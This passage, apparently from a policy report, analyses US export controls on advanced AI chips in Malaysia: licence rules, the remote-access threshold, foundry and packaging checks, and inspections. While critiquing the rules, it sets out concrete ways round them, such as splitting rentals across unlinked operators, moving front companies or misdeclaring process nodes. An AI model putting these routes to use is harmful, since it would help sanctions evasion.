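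The rule for advanced chips dates from October 2022 and first applied to chips bound for China. BIS later widened it to chips going anywhere in the world, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

US jurisdiction stays with the chip after the first sale. If a company in Johor buys an H100 server and later sends it to Shenzhen, the shipment to China needs its own US licence. So does a sale to another company in the same industrial park, because the licence rule for Malaysia also covers "in-country transfers", as BIS calls them. A sale to a Japanese company in Japan would normally need no US licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company. Malaysia requires its own export permit for the shipments to China and Japan, but not for the sale within the industrial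 park, because the server stays in the country.

A Malaysian company can break US law without dealing with an American. US prosecutors may struggle to bring its directors to court, but BIS can put the company on the Entity List. Nvidia and the server makers then have to stop supplying it.

### Who owns the buyer, and who else is involved

The ownership rules refer to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes more than 20 countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). China matters most in Malaysia, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

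The ownership test for buyers took effect on 17 November 2023 and covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in any of these places. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a site in another country. A Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese even if all its staff are in Johor. Having a few Chinese customers does not make a Malaysian citizen's company Chinese, although those customers may matter for a different reason.

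The test can be hard to apply to investment funds, trusts and nominee shareholders. BIS now requires data centres and exporters to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in these countries, so a certificate from the company registry isn't enough.

The supplier should also check the Entity List for every party to the sale, including the forwarder and any company that receives the goods on the way. A listing can require a licence even for products far too slow to fall under 3A090, as with Speedmatrix.

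Subsidiaries make this check harder. In September 2025 BIS extended many listings to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS (2025) then suspended this rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, with the option to prolong the suspension. A supplier therefore needs to check whether the rule is in force on the date of shipment, because that could determine whether it needs a licence to supply a Malaysian company that is 60% owned by a listed firm.

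### How Malaysia's position changed

When Washington first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, the licence requirement applied to China. Buyers in Malaysia, including Chinese companies operating there, could still import the chips freely. The 2023 revision extended the requirement to dozens of other countries that Washington considers risky, including Vietnam but not Malaysia. It also added the ownership test, which restricted some buyers in Malaysia for the first time.

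In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners were to have the easiest terms. JD Supra's list of them includes Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but not Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a company from a country outside this group could have applied for special status to buy computing power equal to up to 320,000 advanced GPUs per country by the end of 2027.

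Exporters were to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule had moved the ownership test for the fastest chips into the same paragraph as the new worldwide licence, so some exporters asked whether BIS was still enforcing the test. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that it was. The guidance also said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

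In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft would reportedly have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for some months. Commerce did not publish the draft as a rule, but Malaysia introduced its own export permit within two weeks of the report.

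In a trade agreement that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar signed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Malaysia agreed to align with US export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining them. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures. It weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia much of its reason to sign. It is safer to read the export-control terms as a statement of what Malaysia was willing to promise in 2025 than as a working obligation. US law alone determines whether a supplier needs a US licence, so these terms do not affect that requirement.

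The table shows how these changes affected an H100 sent to Malaysia, assuming that no party is on the Entity List and nobody plans a military use.

| Period | Buyer with a US parent | Buyer with a Malaysian parent | Buyer with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
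| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence, but reports | Licence | Licence |

An exporter that needs a licence can still make the sale if BIS grants one. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications to sell certain advanced chips to China and Macau case by case. A supplier can therefore need a licence to send a chip to a Malaysian university and still have some chance of getting one to sell a similar chip in Shanghai.

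### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect at once and BIS takes comments afterwards. Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so searching the text for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of it. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and creates two licence requirements that matter in Malaysia, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them. It also tightens the checks that chip factories and assembly plants must make on chip designers.

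Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files reports. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period, with conditions, for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

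The other requirement, in section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers both groups of 3A090 chips and the servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS will review applications case by case.

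Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the 12 million threshold, so 758 of them reach it. They come in servers of eight, so 94 servers stay just below the threshold and 95 exceed it. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 95 servers need about 1.1 megawatts, less than a thousandth of Malaysia's reported data-centre capacity. At US$32,000 a chip, they cost about US$24 million. Five of the newer GB300 racks exceed the threshold on their 16-bit speed alone.

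A cluster of 758 H100s could have done the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. The Chinese company, which released V3 in December 2024, reported that the run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Leading AI companies now train on far larger clusters, so the threshold is low enough to cover serious development work and high enough to leave out small laboratories and most start-ups.

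BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading them over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that run one customer's jobs together would count as one.

A licence can also be required after the chips have been exported. Suppose an operator buys 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks, loses the contract and rents the chips to a company in Hangzhou instead. The chips stay in Malaysia, but BIS says the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

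Operators that provided such services before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Federal Register text gives this period only to data centres with existing Chinese customers, although Johnson reported that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to get the new licences. A supplier with an unshipped order for Malaysia needed a licence from the first day, unless an exemption applied.

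Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the data-centre requirement. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which video comes next on a social media app. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Many Chinese internet companies have businesses in South-East Asia that use such systems, so the exemption could cover a good part of the Chinese demand in Johor. But a GPU that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and the landlord could hardly tell the difference from electricity use.

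### Three buyers

Suppose three companies in Johor each want to buy H100 servers in December 2026, and none of them deals with anyone on the Entity List.

| Question | US cloud company | Malaysian operator with Malaysian customers | Malaysian operator renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in 3A090? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does sending it to Malaysia need a licence? | No, but the supplier reports | Yes | Yes |
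| Does the buyer have a Chinese parent? | No | No | No |
| Will Chinese companies get more than 12 million TPP? | No | No | Yes, about 15.8 million |
| Result | No licence | Licence | Licence for two reasons |

The American company's exemption removes the licence requirement for Malaysia but not the one for data centres with large Chinese customers. If it rented 1,000 H100s in Johor to the same Chinese firm, its supplier would need a licence, unless the customer used them only for recommendations. The company therefore has to know the parent companies of its larger customers and track how many chips in total the Chinese ones can use.

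The supplier of the operator with Malaysian customers still needs a licence, even though nothing about the operator is suspicious. The application will be easier to support if it includes the lease, the power contract, the customers' names and a promise to report any change. The operator can keep running its existing servers for the same customers, because the new requirement for Malaysia applies when chips move or change hands. If it wants to sell those servers to another Malaysian company, it has to consider the licence rule again.

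If the operator with the Chinese customer reduced the rental to 750 H100s, or 11.9 million TPP, section 744.24 would no longer apply. The operator would still need a licence for new chips because they are going to Malaysia, and BIS would presumably ask who would use them. If it had installed the 1,000 chips and signed the customer before 19 November, it would need no new shipment but would have to obtain a licence for the service by 17 February.

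Splitting the chips between two sites would keep an operator below the threshold only if the sites were really separate. Five hundred H100s come to 7.9 million TPP, but two linked sites with 500 each come to 15.8 million. The customer would do better to rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. It would then have 7,000 H100s, but no operator would exceed the threshold as Morrison Foerster describes it. Training one large model across ten companies' networks would be harder than on a single cluster, but the customer could easily use the chips for separate experiments or to serve finished models to its users. BIS could close this gap for new chips by attaching conditions to their licences, but not for chips already in Malaysia.

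### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS says that access to computing power on this scale can help train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It already required a licence to ship the chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement. The argument is persuasive within its limits, because a model trained in Johor is as useful in Beijing as one trained in Shanghai. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years.

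BIS listed the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The public record supports that better for some of them than for others. Singapore has its fraud case and Malaysia its airport seizures, and the company that allegedly received the Super Micro servers was reportedly in Thailand. Brazil does not appear in any of these cases. India is not among the five, although Kondi's shipping records included restricted GPUs that went through India to Hong Kong and China. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but on the public evidence a Malaysian official can reasonably ask why the list includes some transit countries and leaves out others. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can respond by adding countries, but the response will be slow if each one is added only after a new scandal.

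The exemption for American companies is weak in a different way, because an American front company could meet the headquarters test on paper by ordering chips for its own Malaysian branch. The exemption makes sense if BIS assumes that a company with a US parent has more to fear from American courts. Yet prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, the alleged front company for one smuggling route through Malaysia, was in Tampa. The monthly reports are the safeguard, because investigators can compare them with the site and prosecutors could bring charges over a false one.

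Competitors from friendly countries have more reason to complain. A Japanese or German cloud company in Johor now needs the same licence as a Malaysian one, while its American rival does not. The 2025 draft would reportedly have given companies from friendly countries at least temporary relief. The cost of the requirement depends on how long BIS takes to decide. At an assumed rent of US$2 per chip per hour, an operator with 1,000 idle H100s loses about US$1.5 million a month. A three-month wait would cost it about US$4.4 million, or 14% of the price of the chips, excluding lawyers' fees. An operator that orders the chips only after it has the licence would reduce this loss but might lose the customer.

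The law firm Morrison Foerster regards the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. TPP measures speed, not hours of use, so it suits a rental business poorly. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one day a month exceeds 12 million TPP on that day, while one that rents 700 continuously stays below the threshold but uses far more computing over the year. A limit on chip-hours would be closer to what matters in training a model, but operators would have to meter their customers' use and BIS would have to trust the readings.

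The 90-day provision is unclear about what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. BIS says such an operator may "face future export restrictions", which could mean that it loses access to new chips but can keep running its old ones. The rule might instead make the continued service itself a violation. An operator with US$100 million of installed servers and one large Chinese customer would decline slowly under the first reading, but would have to cancel the contract immediately under the second.

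The lawyers also dispute BIS's account of what its earlier rules covered. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 advice on computing services, and concludes that US controls did not bar remote access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". The dispute matters for old contracts because BIS cannot easily punish a company for doing what BIS had said was allowed.

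BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule, and that it had acted on their instructions. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but the BIS staff who answer exporters' questions and decide on licences may not know what the drafters meant by a "linked" data centre.

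BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to publish the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, Johnson reported. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may then change the threshold or the definitions. Operators with existing Chinese customers face their own deadline 29 days later, so most will have to apply for a licence, reduce the service or end it before they know whether BIS will revise the rule.

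## Checks on chips packaged in Malaysian plants

The US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 applies directly to Malaysia's assembly plants, which handle chips at an earlier stage than the licensing rules for servers usually address. The rule is meant to stop a Chinese designer from having an advanced chip made in Taiwan under a false description and packaged abroad. It has little to do with smuggled Nvidia servers, whose chips come from a designer that the US government trusts. It covers only logic chips, which perform calculations, and broadly only those made with 16/14-nanometre or newer processes. Power chips, sensors and many car microcontrollers use older processes, so much of what Malaysian plants package falls outside the rule.

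### Sophgo, Huawei and the demand for packaging

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says Huawei obtained millions of dies through it. Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never had a business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

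A customer can deceive a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, because a design file does not plainly show how fast the finished product will be. Contracts may also forbid the foundry to analyse the file. Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in AI chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which created the new rule, acknowledges that chips with fewer transistors can exceed the AI chip thresholds. It also describes how a customer can avoid suspicion by ordering dies just below the limit, then hiring an assembly firm to build them into a more powerful package.

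Reuters reported in December 2023, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese chip designers had asked Malaysian companies to assemble high-end chips, including GPUs, and that some contracts had been agreed. The designers wanted a supplier outside China in case Washington widened its sanctions. The chairman of Unisem, one of the Ipoh assembly firms, said publicly that many Chinese design houses had come to Malaysia for this reason. According to Reuters, the requests covered only assembly, which broke no US rule. The report is good evidence that Chinese designers wanted Malaysian assembly, but not that they were evading export controls. Public accounts of the Sophgo case do not place any of the company's dies in a Malaysian plant.

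### What the rule presumes

When a foundry or an assembly firm ships one of these logic chips, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the faster group of controlled AI chips, and is meant for data centres. The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome that presumption:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple and MediaTek. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
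2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
3. An approved assembly firm packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Neither BIS's explanation nor the summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff gives a figure for 2028, so a cautious plant would apply the 30 billion limit that year unless BIS said otherwise.

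Nobody has to count transistors. The rule uses an estimate for each die:

approximated transistor count = die area × transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre

The plant then adds up the dies in the package. At commonly published densities, TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a single die reaches the limit at 330 square millimetres. The 5-nanometre process fits about 140 million, so a die reaches the limit at 214 square millimetres. A single 16-nanometre die cannot reach the limit, because the largest die the machines can expose would hold only about 25 billion transistors.

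The formula usually overestimates the number of transistors, because designers never fill a die that densely. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors on a 7-nanometre die of 826 square millimetres, but the formula gives 75 billion. An honest designer can therefore fail the test with a chip that has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Passing on transistor count only removes the presumption that a chip is controlled under 3A090.a. A chip fast enough for 3A090.a is still controlled, and a plant that knew its speed could not rely on the count.

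### Who has to report what

The foundry does most of the paperwork. Every quarter it reports to BIS the name and address of each authorised designer it supplies with chips covered by the rule, along with the products and quantities. It also completes a vetting form, recording among other things whether the designer lacks a website, is overpaying, has ordered more than a company of its size would need, or has given a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the foundry answers yes to any question on the form and cannot explain the answer, it must investigate before shipping.

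An approved assembly firm has less to report. It attests to the transistor count of the finished package. A firm applying for approval must also name all its sites, keep records and agree to US inspections. US officials can therefore inspect a Malaysian plant on the basis of the company's consent rather than Malaysian export-control law, although Malaysia could still object to foreign inspections on its territory.

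### Which plants in Malaysia qualify

BIS's approved assembly list names 24 companies but not their plants. At least four of the companies operate in Malaysia. Intel packages chips in Penang and Kulim, the Taiwanese company ASE has a plant in Penang, and the American company Amkor has one in Selangor, near Kuala Lumpur. The fourth, KESM Industries, is the only Malaysian company on the list and mainly tests chips, including by running them hot for hours to expose weak ones. An attestation must come from the firm that packages the chip, so KESM's listing may be of little use to a designer who needs packaging.

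The local contractors Inari Amertron, Carsem and Unisem are not on the list. Unisem's largest shareholder is Huatian, a Chinese packaging company, and BIS does not accept applications from firms whose ultimate parent is Chinese. TF AMD in Penang, which packages AMD's processors, faces the same obstacle because the Chinese company TongFu Microelectronics owns 85% of it. It can still package ordinary AMD processors, since AMD is an approved designer and AMD's own classification of the chip is enough. But because of its Chinese parent, it would need a licence to receive AMD's AI chips.

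### The changes of November 2026

The presumption determines how a company must classify a chip, and a separate rule sets the licence requirements for that class. The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, so the presumption lost much of its effect when the US government abandoned that requirement in May 2025. A foundry could then presume that a die was an AI chip and still send it from Taiwan to Penang without a licence, provided no Chinese-owned company was receiving it.

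Moolenaar complained in a letter of August 2026 that this had left it unclear whether TSMC could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had said it would not enforce the foundry rule itself. That is doubtful, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a deadline under the rule in April 2026, and it would have had little reason to do so if the government did not plan to enforce it. Two senators also asked in June for tighter controls on contract chipmakers, to stop them making AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

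The November 2026 rule gave the presumption effect again in Malaysia by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent there. It also removed two of the three ways many designers could overcome the presumption. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that attestations by foundries and approved assembly firms no longer count if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Malaysia, the other four newly restricted countries, or any of the dozens that already faced licence requirements. Such a designer now has to be approved or authorised itself.

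Chinese-owned designers cannot become approved or authorised, so they need a licence for every logic chip the presumption covers, however slow. Malaysian designers can apply for approval, but they cannot use the easier authorised status because Malaysia is not in the group of countries that qualify. For designers in those countries, authorised status will soon become temporary. They must apply for full approval by 31 December 2026 and will stay authorised for 180 days after applying, which means until the end of June 2027 if they apply on the last day.

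According to one account, the change targets Chinese investors who set up disguised companies in South-East Asia and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make chips that each stay below the transistor limit. BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced chipmaking in third countries.

The effect on Malaysia's existing assembly business is probably small. A licence exception for manufacturing lets companies send controlled chips to plants outside the embargoed countries if the chips' designer is approved or authorised and the plant has no Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster says the November rule kept this exception. If BIS left the exception's terms as they were in 2025, AMD could have AI chips packaged at ASE's Penang plant without a licence. Jobs that depend on Chinese designers are at much greater risk, though nobody has published a count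 of them.

### An order from an unapproved designer

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur designs a video processor for security cameras. TSMC makes the chip on its 7-nanometre process, and each die measures 180 square millimetres. The company asks a plant in Penang to package it without HBM. BIS has not approved the designer.

Each die counts as about 16 billion transistors, so a package with one die is well below the limit. A package with two counts as 33 billion and exceeds it. Before 19 November 2026, an approved plant such as ASE's could have attested to the one-die version, and TSMC could then have shipped the dies as ordinary chips. The two-die version would have had to wait until January 2027, when the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion. A plant that was not on the approved list could not have attested to either version.

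The plant's attestation has had no effect since 19 November, because the designer is in Malaysia. TSMC must treat even the one-die camera chip as an AI chip and obtain a licence before sending it to Penang. The plant may need another licence to deliver the finished chips to a nearby camera maker. It should therefore find out where the designer and its ultimate parent are based before checking the transistor count.

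The table shows what an approved plant in Penang would need to treat the one-die chip as ordinary if its designer came from somewhere else.

| Designer | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US company | Designer's own status | Designer's own status |
| German start-up | Authorised status, or the plant's attestation | The same, but authorised status is about to become temporary |
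| Philippine start-up | Plant's attestation | Plant's attestation |
| Malaysian start-up | Plant's attestation | BIS approval of the designer; otherwise a licence |
| Chinese-owned company in Penang | Plant's attestation | Not possible; needs a licence |

The rule burdens the Malaysian start-up, whose camera chip poses no evident threat. In 2025 the Malaysian government agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm US$250 million over ten years for designs and training, in the hope of producing Malaysian chips. Companies from that programme will need Washington's approval before they can easily have an advanced chip made in Taiwan. A dishonest designer, however, could move its front company to the Philippines, hide the Chinese owner behind a local shareholder, and still use an approved plant's attestation.

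### What a packaging plant can observe

Staff at an assembly plant know the size of a die because they have to saw the wafer and fit each die to a base. They also know how many dies go into a package and whether HBM is placed beside them, and they can hardly mistake the large base and thousands of connections of an AI chip for those of a camera chip. If the plant also tests the chips, staff can measure how much power they draw, although the designer usually writes the test program and may tell the plant little about what the chip does.

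The transistor estimate depends on which process the foundry used, which the plant cannot easily check. A 400-square-millimetre die is estimated to have 36 billion transistors on the 7-nanometre process but fewer than 12 billion on the 16-nanometre one. If the designer supplies 7-nanometre wafers and says they are 16-nanometre, the plant will attest in good faith to about a third of the correct count. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects the foundry and the assembly firm to verify the count with each other, so the plant should get written confirmation of the process from the foundry.

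Even an accurate count can let an AI chip through. Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5-nanometre process, would have about a quarter of its speed if a designer shrank it to the 214 square millimetres that the limit allows. Its TPP would be around 4,200, below the main threshold of 4,800, and its performance density would still be 19. The smaller chip would still fall under 3A090.a, because the TPP threshold for chips this dense is only 1,600. BIS calls it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the designs companies order now, but a designer who knew the limit could aim just below it and buy four times as many chips. This weakness is the best argument for judging designers by their owners as well as their chips.

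The plant knows least about the final customer. A designer typically has its packaged chips sent to a distributor or a board maker, and the plant has no reason to track them further. The foundry's vetting form would not necessarily help, because it is designed mainly to expose shell companies. Sophgo was a real company with its own products, so the form's questions about websites and email addresses would probably not have raised suspicion. The question about Chinese companies in the corporate structure would have flagged Sophgo, but a front company with hidden owners could answer it falsely.

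By comparing their counts, the foundry and the plant could detect one kind of diversion that neither could find alone. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 340 dies of the camera chip's size. If TSMC shipped 100 wafers for that design and a tenth of the dies were faulty, the plant should produce about 30,000 one-die packages. If it made only 20,000, about 10,000 good dies would be in storage, at another plant or inside undeclared larger packages. The transistor attestation does not require this comparison, but both companies already keep the numbers for billing.

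## Verifying where chips are and who uses them

A company in Malaysia can move, sell or rent out an AI server after it arrives, so suppliers and US officials need to check what happens to the server as well as who ordered it. The table lists the main checks in the order they apply.

| Check | Who does it | What it can establish | Whose agreement it needs in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Supplier | Whether the buyer looks like a real business with no Chinese parent | Nobody's |
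| End-user statement | Buyer signs, supplier keeps | What the buyer promised | The buyer's |
| Pre-licence check | BIS | Whether the buyer and its site exist and fit the order | The buyer's, with the government's cooperation |
| Post-shipment check | BIS | Whether the goods are at the site that day | The operator's, with the government's cooperation |
| Supplier audit | Chipmaker, server maker or hired auditor | Whether the goods are at the site that day | The operator's, usually by contract |
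| Location check | Chipmaker | Roughly where a working chip is | The operator's, to keep the chip online |

US export law applies to the chips in Malaysia, but US officers cannot search buildings there without the company's permission or work in the country without the government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to put the company on its Unverified List, which removes some licensing exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

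### Screening the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists eleven warning signs. Some concern the buyer's history, such as having received no AI chips before the controls began in October 2022, or far more afterwards. Others concern its address, which may be a home, a law office, a virtual office or a building it shares with a blacklisted company. It is also a warning sign if the buyer has hardly any online presence or will not say where its parent company is. Other signs are a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

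Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a warning sign obliges the supplier to ask questions but does not forbid the sale. They add that a supplier may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

Some of these signs are more useful than others in Malaysia. Most of Johor's cloud companies are too new to have bought AI chips before October 2022, so a buyer's history does little to separate suspicious buyers from legitimate ones. Asking about power and space is a better way to expose a shell company, but Megaspeed rented real data centres. The question about Chinese users is the most relevant to Megaspeed's business, but before November 2026 a supplier might have seen no reason to refuse a buyer who answered it honestly.

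BIS also told suppliers to check data centres more closely if they have 10 megawatts or more of power for AI servers. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would run about 7,100 H100s. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when Chinese companies get access to computing power equal to about 758 H100s. A supplier that still used 10 megawatts as its cut-off could overlook a site with nine times that computing power.

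Companies can screen names and owners automatically with commercial databases that combine government blacklists and corporate filings. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough screening as medium in effectiveness, based on judgement rather than tests, because it gives real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get round it. A database with old or incomplete shareholdings will miss a hidden Chinese owner. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who sponsors a bill on chip tracking, suggested in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Washington help Malaysia screen foreign investors and the true owners of data-centre companies (Office of Senator Cotton (2025)). Malaysian officials could demand ownership records that a foreign supplier can only request. But even perfect screening at the time of sale cannot detect a later change of owner or customer.

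### What the buyer signs

The supplier then asks the buyer for an end-user statement. BIS recommends that the statement give the name and role of every company in the transaction, the delivery and installation addresses, and whether the buyer will use, stock, resell or rent out the chips. The buyer should also promise to follow US export rules and to pass them on to its own customers. BIS wants a separate statement from the data centre confirming that the buyer is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. This second statement is harder to fake because it comes from another company, which the supplier can telephone.

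These documents record what someone promised, which is useful mainly after the promise is broken. Singapore's fraud case, for example, rests on alleged lies to suppliers about who would use the servers. A dishonest buyer will still sign, and a truthful statement loses its value when the goods pass to someone else. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors, and how distributors usually sell through many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips.

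An auditor can check the paperwork by picking chips at random and tracing each one through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a moderately resourced smuggler can forge the documents. It also stops working once a foreign company owns the chips, unless that company or its government hands over records. They see its practical use as confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

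### BIS's inspections and the staff to do them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send someone to check in person, either before a licence decision (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). Its *Annual Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025 records 1,840 checks in 73 countries, an average of about 25 per country. Of these, 54 were pre-licence and 1,786 were post-shipment. The checks covered controlled goods of all kinds, and BIS did not break them down by country or product.

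Before the November 2026 rule, BIS usually had no licence application to prompt a pre-licence check in Malaysia. It now receives those applications, but it rarely makes such checks anywhere. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 licence applications, more than 560 for every pre-licence check. A visit before shipment can confirm that a building has racks, cooling and a power contract, but not what the buyer will do with the chips.

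Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. The United States had 11 of these officers abroad in 2025, according to the text of a bill on Congress.wiki. That works out at nearly 150 checks each. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reports that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

The numbers have since grown. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). More than one export control officer may now cover South-East Asia, but he did not say how many of the 25 cover the region, and the figure may include other kinds of staff.

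| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | US$235 million | US$450 million |
| Enforcement budget | US$122 million | US$301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The enforcement figures come from Kessler and the totals from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". More money would help only if BIS knew where to spend it, but GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

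The shortage of officers is less serious for Malaysia's big data centres than it appears from these numbers. Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity would fill 28 sites of 50 megawatts each, so one officer could visit the main buildings in a year. The same officer could not also keep up with the small resellers, warehouses and forwarders, which open and close much more often and where it is easier to lose track of a server.

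A site can also be staged for inspectors. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the group put out dummy servers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

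BIS publishes few inspection results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) mentions the bureau's June 2025 check in Singapore but gives no count of the chips agents found. BIS's annual totals do not list visits in Malaysia separately or give their outcomes, so nobody can use them to calculate how often inspections there find chips missing.

### Audits by suppliers

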